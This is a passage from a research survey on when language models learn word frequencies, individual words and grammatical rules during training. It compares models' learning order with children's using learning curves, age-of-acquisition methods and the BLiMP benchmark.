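| Interjection | Early | Stable |

The second row is partly an artefact of how acquisition is defined. A token counts as acquired when its surprisal has fallen halfway from chance to its lowest value. With a vocabulary of 50,000, chance is 15.6 bits, so a token whose surprisal eventually drops to 3.6 bits counts as acquired at 9.6. A token that never gets below 15 bits counts as acquired at 15.3, which it may reach almost at once. Chang and colleagues checked 122 tokens that had very low 5-gram probabilities and very early ages of acquisition. For 96% of them, surprisal never improved on chance by more than 5%, which means the model had hardly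 learned them at all.

Models temporarily got worse at predicting some tokens that they eventually learned well. Of 269 tokens with low final surprisal but high forgettability, 92% had a sudden rise in surprisal of more than 2.5 bits and later recovered. A rise of that size cuts a token's probability by a factor of more than five. The model need not have got worse overall, because a model that stops predicting common words everywhere will lose some guesses that were correct only because the word was common.

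The peaks and dips were similar across runs. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than to 99.93% of other tokens' curves. The runs had different initial weights and data orders, so the shared changes can't be explained by chance or by a particular batch of text. Chang and colleagues infer that a model must reach a certain state before it can learn some predictions. This is reasonable, but the curves do not show which earlier skill a given prediction depends on.

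### Changes in the output layer

The move away from word frequency in Pythia overlaps with a reorganisation of its readout. To track this reorganisation, He and colleagues took the readout matrix at 32 checkpoints and decomposed each token's row into a small number of shared directions called features. Each feature keeps its identity throughout training, so they could plot its strength across checkpoints. They combined six measures of change, including how far the features rotate and how much their strengths shift.

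In three Pythia models, the combined score was highest between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of training. Twenty of the 21 fitted decompositions gave this window. The window is narrow partly because every candidate window spanned roughly a threefold increase in steps. Simpler measures of movement in the readout peaked slightly earlier, by step 256 or 512. In OLMo 2 7B, the best window was steps 9,000 to 28,000, but its score was not clearly distinguishable from the chance baseline.

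The readout also acquires information about meaning at around this time. For Pythia-160M, He and colleagues trained probes to recognise 35 broad word categories, such as animals, from the readout rows. By step 1,000 all 35 were decodable, and 33 had made their largest gain after step 128. When variants such as "dog" and "Dog" were not split between training and test data, 34 of the 35 were still decodable.

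About 24% of the features in Pythia-1B peaked early and then decayed, whereas OLMo 2 7B had few such features. He et al. suggest that these early features may reflect the unigram stage. But their OLMo series starts at step 150, so missing checkpoints could explain the difference. To test this, they refitted the Pythia-1B decomposition using only checkpoints from step 256 onwards, and the share of early-decaying features fell to 0.02%. The model was the same, so a model family without very early checkpoints can appear to lack a stage it may have gone through. The share also varied widely with the decomposition's settings, so the 24% is a rough figure at best.

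How fast the readout learns also affects when the n-gram stages occur. When He and colleagues applied the step-1,000 readout to Pythia-1B's activations from step 256, the loss fell by 1.50 nats. The earlier activations therefore probably contained more information about the context than the model's nearly unigram predictions reflected. In small models trained for the purpose, raising only the readout's learning rate made its features peak earlier, while halving the warm-up did not change the timing.

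### Abrupt or gradual?

In Pythia, the loss on unigram and bigram text reached its low point by step 256, then rose until about step 1,024. The stretch from step 256 to 1,024 looks like a spike on a linear axis, where it takes up about half a percent of the width, and like a slope on a logarithmic axis, where it takes up about 12%. It covers 1.6 billion tokens and two doublings of the step count, so the change is quick relative to the whole run but gradual relative to the training before it. Loss is continuous, so a scoring threshold did not create the pattern, but a sharper change could still have occurred between two checkpoints.

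In the runs by Chang and colleagues, the overall loss fell smoothly even though the loss on many individual tokens rose and fell sharply. Late changes are hard to date precisely because the checkpoints were 25,000 steps, or about 800 million tokens, apart by the end of the runs.

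## When does a language model learn a word?

A model's surprisal for a word usually falls over thousands of training steps, so when the word counts as learned depends on the threshold researchers choose. By the usual method, models learn common words first, and word frequency explains nearly all of the order in which they learn words. Children learn words in a very different order, and training models on about as much text as a child encounters has hardly brought the models' order closer to children's.

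### From a learning curve to an age

Chang and Bergen introduced the method in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*. They took their words from the MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventory (CDI), a checklist on which parents mark the words their child says. For each word, they:

1. collected up to 512 passages containing the word from text held out of training;
2. computed the model's surprisal for the word in each passage at about 200 checkpoints, and averaged over the passages;
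3. fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the averages, with the logarithm of the training step on the horizontal axis;
4. set a cut-off halfway between the surprisal of a random guess and the lowest surprisal the model reached for that word;
5. read off the step at which the sigmoid crossed the cut-off.

Their vocabulary had about 30,000 tokens, so a random guess has a surprisal of 14.9 bits. Suppose the averages for "spoon" were as follows (the numbers are invented):

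| Training step | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average surprisal (bits) | 14.8 | 13.2 | 7.5 | 5.1 | 4.9 |

The cut-off is (14.9 + 4.9) ÷ 2 = 9.9 bits. The fitted curve crosses it at about step 4,000, so the age of acquisition is log₁₀ 4,000, or 3.6. On this scale, an increase of 0.3 means twice as many steps.

At 9.9 bits, the model typically gives "spoon" a probability of about 1 in 1,000 where "spoon" is the right word, which is about 30 times better than chance but far from mastery. The model's cut-off is the point where it has made half of its improvement, so it isn't equivalent to the usual cut-off for children, which is the age at which half of them say the word.

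The choice of 50% as the cut-off matters little for the main results. When Chang and Bergen tried other cut-offs in steps of 10%, nearly all the significant predictors kept the same direction. Using the midpoint of the sigmoid instead worked badly. In one model, the fitted curve for the word "for" started at more than 150,000 bits, which put the midpoint at a tiny fraction of the first training step.

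A finished model's surprisal at a word correlated at about 0.9 with the age at which the model learned it, but mostly because both depend on word frequency. With frequency removed, the correlation fell to between 0.22 and 0.46, so final surprisal is a limited substitute for measuring age from checkpoints, though it takes less computation.

### Which words come first

Chang and Bergen trained GPT-2, BERT and two LSTMs on books and Wikipedia for a million steps each. LSTMs are an older design that processes text one token at a time. GPT-2 and one LSTM used only the words before the one being predicted, while BERT and the other LSTM (the BiLSTM) used the words on both sides. Chang and Bergen could test 611 of the 651 CDI words, because those were single tokens. They then regressed each word's age of acquisition in the models on five properties, and ran a second regression for children. The children's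 word frequencies and utterance lengths came from CHILDES, a collection of transcripts of conversations with children.

| Property of the word | Four language models | Children |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent | Earlier; explains 91–94% of the variance by itself | Earlier; explains about 1% by itself |
| Occurs in longer utterances | Later, except in the one-directional LSTM | Later |
| Has more letters | Earlier | Later |
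| More concrete | No significant effect | Earlier |
| Word class | GPT-2 and LSTM: nouns and function words after verbs and adjectives. BERT and BiLSTM: no significant effect | Nouns before verbs and adjectives, function words last |
| All five together | 92–95% of the variance | 43% |

The first words that all four models learned included "a", "the", "she" and "with", and the last included "giraffe", "popsicle" and "kitty". Children's first words included "ball", "daddy" and "woof", and their last included "if", "which" and "basement". The effect of word length in the models is odd, because they have no access to spelling. Chang and Bergen suggest that short words tend to have more meanings, which would make them harder to predict.

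The 1% figure understates how much frequency matters to children, because function words are very common but children learn them late, which hides the trend among other words. *From Exposure to Expectation* (Portillo López, 2026) looked only at nouns and found, across 225 Spanish ones, a correlation of −0.59 between a noun's frequency in speech to children and its age of acquisition. In English, *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt, 2025) found that concreteness alone explained 26% of the variance in age of acquisition, word class alone 20%, and frequency alone almost none. But dropping frequency from the full set of predictors lowered the explained variance from 42% to 36%.

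Some of the difference between models and children comes from their exposure to language. The models were trained on 852 million tokens of written English, whereas a child hears roughly 19 million words in four years. The log frequencies of the CDI words in that text and in CHILDES had a correlation of only 0.78.

### The plateau at word frequency

The curves of single words also show this early reliance on word frequency. A word's average surprisal first moves towards its unigram surprisal, levels off there, and then falls once the model begins to use context. For a rare word, surprisal can rise at first. "Lollipop" is so rare that its unigram surprisal is higher than that of a random guess, so the LSTM got worse at predicting it before it got better.

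A single sigmoid has only one drop, so it can't fit such a curve. In *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, Ma, Wang and Chai (2024) therefore fitted a double sigmoid, which has two drops with a level stretch between them. The height of that stretch corresponded closely to the word's unigram surprisal, which supports the explanation.

The plateau also affects what an age of acquisition means. The lowest surprisal the LSTM reached on "for" was 4.4 bits, so the cut-off was about 9.7 bits, or a probability of 1 in 800. "For" makes up more than 1 in 800 words of English text, so a model that knew only word frequencies would already count as having acquired it. For very common words, the age of acquisition therefore marks when the model learned the word's frequency, while for words like "lollipop" it marks when the model learned to use context. This is probably one reason frequency predicts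 the models' ages of acquisition so well.

### What surprisal in real sentences misses

Chang and Bergen measured surprisal only where the word actually occurred. By that measure, a model that gave "the" a high probability everywhere would do very well on "the", and models early in training come close to doing that. Ficarra and colleagues argue that knowing a word includes knowing where it does not belong. They compared nine measures, which they call signatures, by combining three sets of contexts with three ways of scoring. The contexts were those followed by the word (positive), those followed by a different word (negative), and all of them together. The scores were:

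- **True:** the average surprisal over contexts from a corpus. With positive contexts, this is Chang and Bergen's measure.
- **Intrinsic:** the same average, but weighted by the model's own probabilities instead of the corpus's.
- **Reference:** the average of |log q(w | c) − log r(w | c)|, where q is the model's probability for word w in context c, and r is the probability from Llama-3.1-8B, a larger finished model.

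The reference score is useful in negative contexts because a word may be acceptable even where the writer chose another. A good model should not give such a word a probability near zero.

They trained GPT-2 models on three corpora, with three seeds each. Several signatures rose and fell during training, so a halfway cut-off would not work, and they dated each word to the first checkpoint after which its signature stayed within a small tolerance. That checkpoint marks the end of learning rather than the middle, so their ages of acquisition are not directly comparable with Chang and Bergen's.

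The signatures based on positive contexts agreed fairly well with one another, but most other pairs correlated weakly or negatively. No signature's ages of acquisition had a correlation with children's stronger than 0.31 in either direction. Ficarra and colleagues conclude that the signatures capture complementary information and that nobody should rely on just one.

That may be right, but noise could also produce weak agreement. The age depends on when a curve settles, so a small late fluctuation can shift it. For models trained on the largest corpus, the five word properties explained 62% of the variance in ages from positive-context surprisal, but only 3% in ages from the reference score in negative contexts. Many curves also never settled. In models trained on child-directed speech, the intrinsic score in negative contexts gave usable ages for only 77 of 262 words.

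Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2025) raise a different objection in *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it*. They paired real words with invented ones, such as "sending" with "monding", and checked which word in each pair had lower surprisal under the model. The table shows the results for common words.

| Where the word appears | Pythia-1B (subword tokens) | Llama, 22M parameters (characters) |
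|---|---|---|
| In a sentence where it fits | 97.7% | 99.8% |
| In a sentence where it doesn't fit | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| After a single space | 87.5% | 99.0% |

So a subword model's good results in natural sentences depend heavily on the surrounding words. In the small character models, word knowledge developed before grammar, while in the subword models the two improved together.

The gap may be partly an artefact, because Bunzeck and Zarrieß averaged surprisal over the pieces of each word. Subword tokenizers tend to cut an invented word into more pieces than a common real word, and the later pieces may be easy to predict. The invented word can have a lower average surprisal even when it is less probable as a whole. Character models avoid the problem because the words in each pair have the same length.

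### Child-scale text, other languages and interaction

If the models' unusual training text caused the mismatch with children, more child-like text should reduce it. Ficarra and colleagues compared models trained on about 600 million words of mixed text, a 100-million-word corpus from the BabyLM Challenge (a competition to train models on roughly as much text as an adolescent has encountered), and 29 million tokens from CHILDES. On some signatures, the BabyLM models came closest to children but still didn't match them closely. The CHILDES models did no better, although CHILDES most resembles what young children hear. Because the corpora differed in both size and content, the comparison can't separate the effects of size from those of content.

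*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes an optional test that uses a model's average surprisals to predict the ages at which children learn words, and measures the error in months. A model's surprisals could predict these ages even if the model had learned the words in a different order. For Spanish words, Portillo López took six surprisal measures from three fully trained models, and all six correlated with children's ages, at 0.14 to 0.31. Once the regression included word frequency and length, no measure explained more than an additional 1.1% of the variance.

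The kinds of sentences in the training text may also affect word learning. *BabyBabelLM* (2025), a collection of child-scale training data in many languages, cites German experiments in which fragmentary constructions helped models learn words, while complex ones helped them learn syntax.

Ma, Wang and Chai changed how the model learns by adding feedback from a trained teacher model. A GPT-2 student and the teacher completed the same sentence openings, and a reward favoured text that a model would normally produce later in training. One step in four used this feedback instead of ordinary prediction. With the BabyLM corpus, the age of acquisition for CDI words, taken from the average curve, fell from about step 850 to step 125. The advantage shrank at stricter cut-offs, and the final vocabulary was the same size. The step counts also exclude the teacher's own 100,000 training steps. The experiment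 shows that feedback can speed up word learning, but the researchers did not test whether it made the order in which words were learned more like children's.

In *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds*, Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave a model images from before and after an action along with a description, and trained it to predict the missing image as well as the words. Compared with training on the words alone, the best mixtures of image and word prediction led the model to learn verbs 0.13 to 0.19 earlier on the log scale, or in 26% to 35% fewer steps, but nouns only 0.02 to 0.06 earlier. The speedup for verbs was limited to those that describe a result, such as "slice", rather than a manner, such as "pet".

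This is good evidence that access to a visible world changes which words a model learns early, but not that it makes the order more child-like. The study didn't compare the results with the ages at which children learn words. Children learning English tend to acquire nouns before verbs, so a boost mainly for verbs might even make the model's order less like theirs.

### Are words learned in jumps?

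Averaged over contexts, a word's surprisal falls gradually. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, measured how steeply each word's curve falls. If p is the share of the total drop in surprisal still to come, the slope is the rate at which log((1 − p)/p) rises with the natural logarithm of the amount of training. GPT-2 models trained on 24 million words of child-directed speech had a median slope of 1.16. At that slope, reaching 90% of the drop takes about 44 times as much training as reaching 10%. The invented curve for "spoon" has this slope, and reaches 10% at about step 600 and 90% at about step 26,000.

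Children's slopes, measured over age instead of training, were between 10.6 and 13.3 in five datasets. At a slope of 12, the probability that a child says a given word rises from 10% to 90% between, for example, 18 and 26 months. Chang and Bergen's four models had slopes similar to Frank's, as did a series of models trained separately on 0.5 to 24 million words, so the contrast with children is not limited to GPT-2 or to repeated passes through a small corpus.

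However, the children's slope describes whether a child says a word, while the models' slope describes an average over about 50 contexts. Averaging over contexts can make sudden jumps look gradual, just as averaging over skills or seeds can. Frank found a similar effect in the children's data, where pooling children who learned a word at different ages reduced the estimated slope to around 60% of its true value in three of the five datasets. Frank corrected for this in children but did not make a similar correction for contexts in models. An effect of that size would leave most of the tenfold gap in place, but a word's contexts may differ from one another far more than children do.

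Averaging over contexts should blur the second drop in a word's curve more than the first. A model that predicts from frequency alone gives a word the same probability everywhere, so the first drop, to the unigram plateau, happens in all contexts at once. The second depends on how well the model can use each context, so its timing can vary between them. Curves for single tokens in one context sometimes rise or fall sharply, so a model's prediction of a word in a given sentence can change quickly even though its average performance on the word improves slowly.

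## In what order do language models learn grammar?

Language models learn to choose correct word forms, and to match a verb to the noun just before it, within roughly the first billion tokens. They learn agreement across an intervening phrase soon after. They learn rules that depend on distant words or on meaning later, or not at all. This order is largely the same for models of different sizes and designs. However, some of the early gains on grammar tests come from relying on word frequency and neighbouring words, so a rising score doesn't always mean a model has learned the rule.

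### The BLiMP benchmark

Most studies of this question use the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues introduced in *BLiMP* (2019). It covers 12 grammatical phenomena through 67 narrower tests called paradigms, each with 1,000 sentence pairs. A program generated the sentences from templates that linguists wrote. Scoring compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the two whole sentences in each pair.

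| Phenomenon | Grammatical | Ungrammatical | 5-gram model | GPT-2 Large | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. | 47.9% | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| Subject–verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | 60.3% | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| Filler-gap dependencies | Brett knew what many waiters find. | Brett knew that many waiters find. | 60.2% | 81.3% | 86.9% |
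| Negative polarity items | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. | 45.5% | 78.9% | 88.1% |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than six guys. | No boy knew at most six guys. | 53.5% | 71.3% | 86.6% |
| Island effects | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? | 57.2% | 70.6% | 84.9% |

In a filler-gap dependency, a word such as "what" stands in for something missing later in the sentence, here the object of "find". An island is a phrase that such a word cannot be moved out of, so "bikes" has to move to the front together with "which". A negative polarity item is a word such as "ever" that normally needs a negation or something similar before it.

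Individual paid raters agreed with the benchmark on 88.6% of pairs overall, and their majority vote agreed on 96.4%. A model that averages 80% is therefore only 8.6 points below the average individual rater.

### How models learn agreement

Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, followed subject–verb agreement through the PolyPythias runs. They separated the test sentences by the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of any attractor, a noun between the subject and the verb. The models seemed to choose the more common verb form at first, then the form that matched the preceding noun, and finally to make more use of the wider context. The table shows how a model would do if it followed either of the first two strategies perfectly.

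| Opening | Correct verb | Using only word frequency | Using only the preceding noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key | is | Right | Right |
| The keys | are | Wrong | Right |
| The key to the cabinets | is | Right | Wrong |
| The keys to the cabinet | are | Wrong | Wrong |

Both strategies get two of the four right, so a model that switched from one to the other would still average 50%. Something similar happened in the Pythia models, which at first nearly always preferred "is" to "are". Between about steps 128 and 512 (0.3 to 1.1 billion tokens), accuracy rose sharply for plural subjects directly before the verb and fell sharply for singular subjects followed by a plural attractor. The average over all conditions barely changed until steps 256 to 512.

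The pattern was reversed for other verbs, because their plural form ("know") is more common than their singular ("knows"). The phases generally came later for verbs whose singular form the tokenizer splits in two. This delay fits the progression from unigrams to longer n-grams, since the model needs context from one token further back. Michaelov and Arnett leave open whether the models follow n-gram statistics or just use more and more context.

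*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) dated the final phase in Pythia-1B and ten runs of Pythia-410M. All its main test sentences had a phrase such as "to the cabinet" between the subject and the verb. Every model scored below 2% at step 512, but at step 2,000 (4.2 billion tokens) the median score of the 410M runs was 96.9%. The scoring exaggerates the jump, because a pair of sentences counted only if the model chose the right verb for both the singular and the plural subject. A model that always preferred "is" therefore got 0%, although it would have got 50% if each sentence had been scored separately.

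Accuracy later fell. The median of the 410M runs was 91.7% at the end of training, and Pythia-1B dropped from 99.0% at step 2,000 to 94.8%. Pythia-1B's remaining errors were on sentences where the attractor differed in number from the subject. Its average preference for the correct verb had grown slightly, so the decline affected a few difficult sentences rather than agreement as a whole.

A model's output can lag behind its activations by an amount that differs between grammatical constructions. He and colleagues found that a probe could read the subject's number from Pythia-6.9B's activations by step 512. The model's output had improved by step 1,000 for simple sentences and for those with a phrase between subject and verb, but when a relative clause separated the two, the output still lagged behind the probe at the end of training. For BLiMP's anaphor agreement, the probe and output improved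 together. Wang and colleagues also found an internal signal for subject–verb agreement that preceded the steepest rise in the corresponding BLiMP scores.

### The order in steps and tokens

*CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) extended the timeline to trillions of tokens by testing checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B and 13B on BLiMP and on its own benchmark for constructional meaning, which is the meaning a sentence pattern adds beyond its individual words. The table combines these results with the results on agreement and the word-form tests by Shirin Abkenar and colleagues.

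| Skill | Models | When scores improve | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word forms, such as "these stars" | Pythia, 70M to 12B | From about 100M tokens or earlier, levelling off between 1B and 10B | Shirin Abkenar and colleagues |
| "Is" or "are" directly after the subject | Pythia, 14M to 410M | Steepest at steps 128 to 512 (0.3B to 1.1B tokens) | Michaelov and Arnett |
| "Is" or "are" after "to the cabinet" | Pythia, 410M and 1B | Steps 512 to 2,000 (1.1B to 4.2B tokens) | Yao and colleagues |
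| BLiMP as a whole | OLMo 2, 7B and 13B | About 80% by 50B tokens, then one or two points more | Oba and Sugawara |
| Constructional meaning | OLMo 2, 7B and 13B | From about 10B tokens to the end of training | Oba and Sugawara |

The Pythia and OLMo rows are only roughly comparable. The BLiMP average also combines phenomena on which models score very differently. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, collected BLiMP scores from 25 papers. The median score was above 85% for every kind of agreement, but below 75% for negative polarity items, quantifiers, islands, argument structure (which objects a verb can take) and binding (which noun a pronoun can refer to). A model's average can therefore level off at 80% when the model has nearly mastered agreement but is still far from mastering several other phenomena.

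### Separate models trained on more or less text

Some of the best-known learning curves for grammar come from *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020), which compared separately trained RoBERTa models (masked language models based on BERT) rather than checkpoints from a single run. Each model had finished training on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion or about 30 billion words. Nearly all the improvement on agreement came between 1 and 10 million words. For filler-gap dependencies and islands, 90% of the improvement was spread between 1 and 100 million. None of the models learned the quantifier paradigms well.

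RoBERTa models trained on different amounts of text learn grammar in an order similar to the one seen across checkpoints, but the amounts of text can't be compared directly. At step 512, a Pythia model has processed about 1.1 billion tokens and still fails at agreement across a phrase, while the RoBERTa models needed only 10 million words to learn most of what they ever learned about agreement. The tests differ, but a likely reason is that Pythia's weights had been updated only 512 times, whereas a full run on a small corpus can go over the same text many times. Zhang and colleagues' curves show how much text a model needs to learn a phenomenon, not when it appears during a long run.

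Accuracy also depends on the amount of training text. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian benchmark of the same kind, reports that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of that amount, even after controlling for the number of updates. Binding and the movement of words out of phrases remained difficult, as in English.

Extrapolating from small models can also mislead. Warstadt and colleagues trained LSTMs on different amounts of text, up to 83 million tokens. Each doubling of the text added about 6 percentage points of accuracy on anaphor agreement, but less than 1 on negative polarity items and less than half a point on islands. From these slopes, they estimated that their LSTM and a transformer of the time would need well over 10²⁰ tokens to match people on the hardest phenomena. Yet GPT-2 Large, trained on an estimated 8 billion tokens, scored 70.6% on islands, compared with 46.6% for the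 LSTM. This 24-point difference is about ten times what the LSTM's slope would predict. The two models differ in design, but accuracy may also follow an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first.

### Do different models share the order?

*The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, by Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues, lists each checkpoint's accuracies on the 67 BLiMP paradigms and correlates these lists across models. Small GPT-2 models with different seeds were already very similar by step 10,000. A smaller and a larger GPT-2 correlated at above 0.9 when matched by perplexity, a measure derived from the loss, instead of by step. They also tended to get the same individual sentence pairs right, with an agreement of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing the training text made more difference than changing the seed, mainly early in training.

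Choshen and colleagues have better evidence of a shared order than a high correlation, which could simply mean that some paradigms are easy and others hard throughout training. They compared checkpoints of the smaller GPT-2 with a fixed checkpoint of the larger one. The similarity peaked when the two had about the same average accuracy, then fell as the smaller model overtook the fixed checkpoint, as expected if both models learn the paradigms in the same order. A 5-gram model did not fit the pattern, so similar overall accuracy is not enough to produce it. But the smaller GPT-2's average accuracy never exceeded 67%, so its curve covers only part of what larger models learn.

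### Comparison with children

Like children, GPT-2 models acquire grammatical structures in a fairly consistent order. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 of these models with different seeds on Wikipedia text and tested them every 100 steps on 96 sets of minimal pairs, from BLiMP and two other collections. By the end of training, all the models scored above chance on 64 of the sets. A set counted as acquired when a model reached 90% of its final accuracy on it, and the order of acquisition had an average correlation of 0.74 between models.

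The models learned skills in a systematic order, but they did not finish one before starting the next. Within the first 300 steps, or roughly 2.5 million tokens, accuracy had begun to improve on 95% of the tests, including those for the skills acquired last. Evanson and colleagues call this parallel learning. It is good evidence against a strict sequence of skills, though an early rise in accuracy may not mean that the model has begun to learn the skill being tested. If the correct sentence in a pair contains the more common word, accuracy will improve as soon as the model learns word frequencies.

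They compared the models with published data on 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 months to 6 years, using one grammatical structure from each of three proposed stages of acquisition.

| Stage | What the children produced | What the models were tested on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple sentences with a subject and a verb | Agreement in simple sentences |
| 2 | Questions with words such as "what" | Agreement in questions |
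| 3 | Relative clauses | Agreement across a relative clause |

The order matched the children's in 46 of the 48 models. Random orders would have matched in about eight, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the comparison has only three points, and choosing between two English verb forms is a different task from using a structure in spontaneous Hebrew speech.

The result also depends on what counts as learned. For this comparison, Evanson and colleagues counted a skill as learned once accuracy reached 55%. When they instead used 90% of final accuracy as the threshold, agreement in simple sentences was one of the last skills the models learned.

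The models did not learn a rule for the third structure. When the subject and the attractor differed in number, accuracy on agreement across a relative clause never rose above chance, and in questions it barely reached chance. A much larger GPT-2, trained on far more text, scored above 75% on such sentences. The small models' results are evidence that the later structures are harder for them too, but only weak evidence that models and children learn grammar in the same way.

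### Frequency, distance and lexical cues

Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learn agreement first because it usually links nearby words and because many sentences contain several examples of it. Filler-gap dependencies tend to be longer and are much rarer. Since agreement has both advantages, its learning curve cannot show which matters more.

Tests on fully trained models suggest that the distance between words that must agree has a limited effect by itself. When Warstadt and colleagues inserted an adjective between a determiner and its noun, as in "that nice man", the neural models' accuracy fell by only 3 to 5 percentage points, while the 5-gram model's fell by 35. A misleading noun between subject and verb had a larger effect on GPT-2 Large, which lost 22 points, and the LSTM, which lost 20, but another transformer lost only 5. Choshen and colleagues found that neither sentence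 length nor the depth of a sentence's grammatical structure was a good predictor of which paradigms were difficult for a model.

GPT-2 Large had trouble with argument structure, even though a verb and its object are usually next to each other. It scored 78.3% on these paradigms, nearly 12 points below individual people. Warstadt and colleagues suggest that argument structure is difficult because it is tied to meaning, since the objects a verb can take depend on the kind of event it describes. They add that verbs' secondary meanings complicate the judgements. "Boast", for example, normally takes no object, but a spa can boast ten pools.

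The effect of frequency is harder to test. Evanson and colleagues could not separate it from the effect of complexity, since nested sentences are both rarer and more complex. They cite a study in which models learned rarer phenomena later in training, but from fewer examples. More training text also helps with some grammatical phenomena more than others. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, the best models trained on child-scale corpora beat Llama 2 by a wide margin on islands, although Llama 2 was trained on far more text. Llama 2 did better on quantifiers.

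The third explanation is that a model can pass or fail some paradigms because of a cue in the individual words, such as their frequency. Choshen and colleagues tested a unigram model, which uses only word frequency, on BLiMP. It scored 100% on seven paradigms, 98.1% on another and 0% on eight. Their small GPT-2 succeeded from the outset on six of the eight paradigms with high unigram scores. On three of the eight where the unigram model scored 0%, GPT-2 also began at 0% and then improved. The order in which scores rise therefore partly reflects which sentence in each pair has the more common words, at least early in training.

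Lexical preferences can also affect later scores. Several filler-gap paradigms test the choice between "that" and a word such as "what". Warstadt and colleagues found that models did well when the ungrammatical sentence lacked a gap it needed, but failed when it contained a gap it shouldn't have. A model that had learned how these words relate to gaps should do well on both.

### Scores that dip or never rise

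Agreement scores rise steeply, but other scores follow very different curves. When Choshen and colleagues grouped the paradigms by field, accuracy on the morphological ones rose gradually and together, to a median of 85%, while accuracy on the group that combines syntax with semantics levelled off near chance. When they instead grouped the curves by shape, they found some paradigms that the model solved almost immediately and others on which accuracy fell, in some cases nearly to zero.

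Two of the paradigms on which accuracy falls can be solved with simple shortcuts. In one, a model can get every pair right by always preferring pronouns such as "she" to reflexives such as "herself". In the other, it only has to prefer "not ever" to combinations such as "probably ever". Accuracy on these pairs can fall when a model stops relying on short word sequences, so its early success probably didn't come from knowing the rule, and the later decline need not mean that it forgot any grammar.

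Bunzeck and Zarrieß, in *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, found similarly varied learning curves in small Llama models and in Pythia. Many curves rose quickly and then flattened, but others were S-shaped, U-shaped or erratic. On some paradigms, even large models continued to assign a higher probability to the ungrammatical sentence.

### Word forms and word meanings

Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found that Pythia and Olmo 3 came to make the correct word form about 30 to 35 times as probable as the incorrect one, after which the ratio levelled off. Pythia reached this level after 1 to 10 billion tokens, and Olmo 3 after 10 to 100 billion. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which compares models' features at different checkpoints, reports similar results for early training. At 128 million tokens, the features reflected individual words and simple word forms, and by 1 billion they included slightly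 more abstract patterns such as irregular plurals.

Larger models were not always better. Pythia-6.9B ranked "Smiles indicate happy" above "Smiles indicate happiness", although the 410M and 1B models ranked the pair correctly. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues attribute this to how often "smiles" and "happy" occur together in web text. The test has so few sentence pairs that one reversal is weak evidence about the effect of size.

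Shirin Abkenar and colleagues also measured when the models' vectors for the test words (embeddings) stopped changing direction. At each checkpoint, they computed the cosine similarity between a word's vector and its final version, which is 1 when the two point the same way. The vectors settled after about 100 billion tokens in Pythia and about 2 trillion in Olmo 3, much later than the word-form scores did. They conclude that models master morphology before meaning.

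The measurement doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the similarity has to reach 1 at the final checkpoint whatever the model has learned about meaning. In both families, it levelled off about a third of the way through the run, even though Olmo 3's run was roughly twenty times as long. The timing may therefore depend on the run's length, perhaps through the learning rate, rather than on how much text a model needs to learn what words mean. Probes could identify broad categories such as animals from Pythia-160M's readout by step 1,000, so some information about meaning was certainly present earlier.

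### The meaning of constructions

The benchmark by Oba and Sugawara covers nine constructions. One item begins "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma." It continues with the statement that helping Emma is more difficult than helping Lisa, and the model should give this statement a higher probability than the same statement with the names reversed. Another construction requires working out who gave and who received a gift. The majority vote of human readers matched the intended answer on 96.65% of the 896 items checked.

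BLiMP scores for OLMo 2 levelled off at around 50 billion tokens, but scores for constructional meaning kept rising until the end of pretraining. The models seem to have passed through a stage of shortcuts here too. After "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt", for example, a model might correctly identify Gianna as the provider, but still choose Gianna when the names were swapped. Oba and Sugawara measured the difference in accuracy between original and swapped sentences, which was small early on, when the models were close to guessing, then grew, and shrank again towards the end.

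However, a BLiMP pair tests a single sentence, whereas these items require the model to relate two sentences and understand expressions such as "more difficult than". Some of the late improvement may therefore come from better general reading comprehension. Familiar words also help. When Oba and Sugawara replaced the main words in four constructions with invented ones, the accuracy of the fully trained Llama 3.1 70B fell to only slightly above chance.

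Single constructions could have improved quickly even though the average rise looks gradual. The average covers nine constructions and was measured at about a dozen checkpoints, most of them late in the run and hundreds of billions of tokens apart.

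## Does grammar depend on attention that follows syntax?

Grammar depends partly on attention that follows syntax. In BERT, attention heads start to focus on grammatically related words during a short period of training, and scores on grammar tests jump soon afterwards. When researchers penalised this kind of attention, the models' grammar got worse, but they kept most of their grammatical ability. Models that predict the next token show a similar sequence, but the causal evidence for them comes from very small models.

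### Reading a parse from attention

A dependency parse links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, called its parent. In "The bird builds ugly nests", "the" depends on "bird" and "ugly" depends on "nests". "Bird" and "nests" depend on "builds" as its subject and object, and "builds" has no parent.

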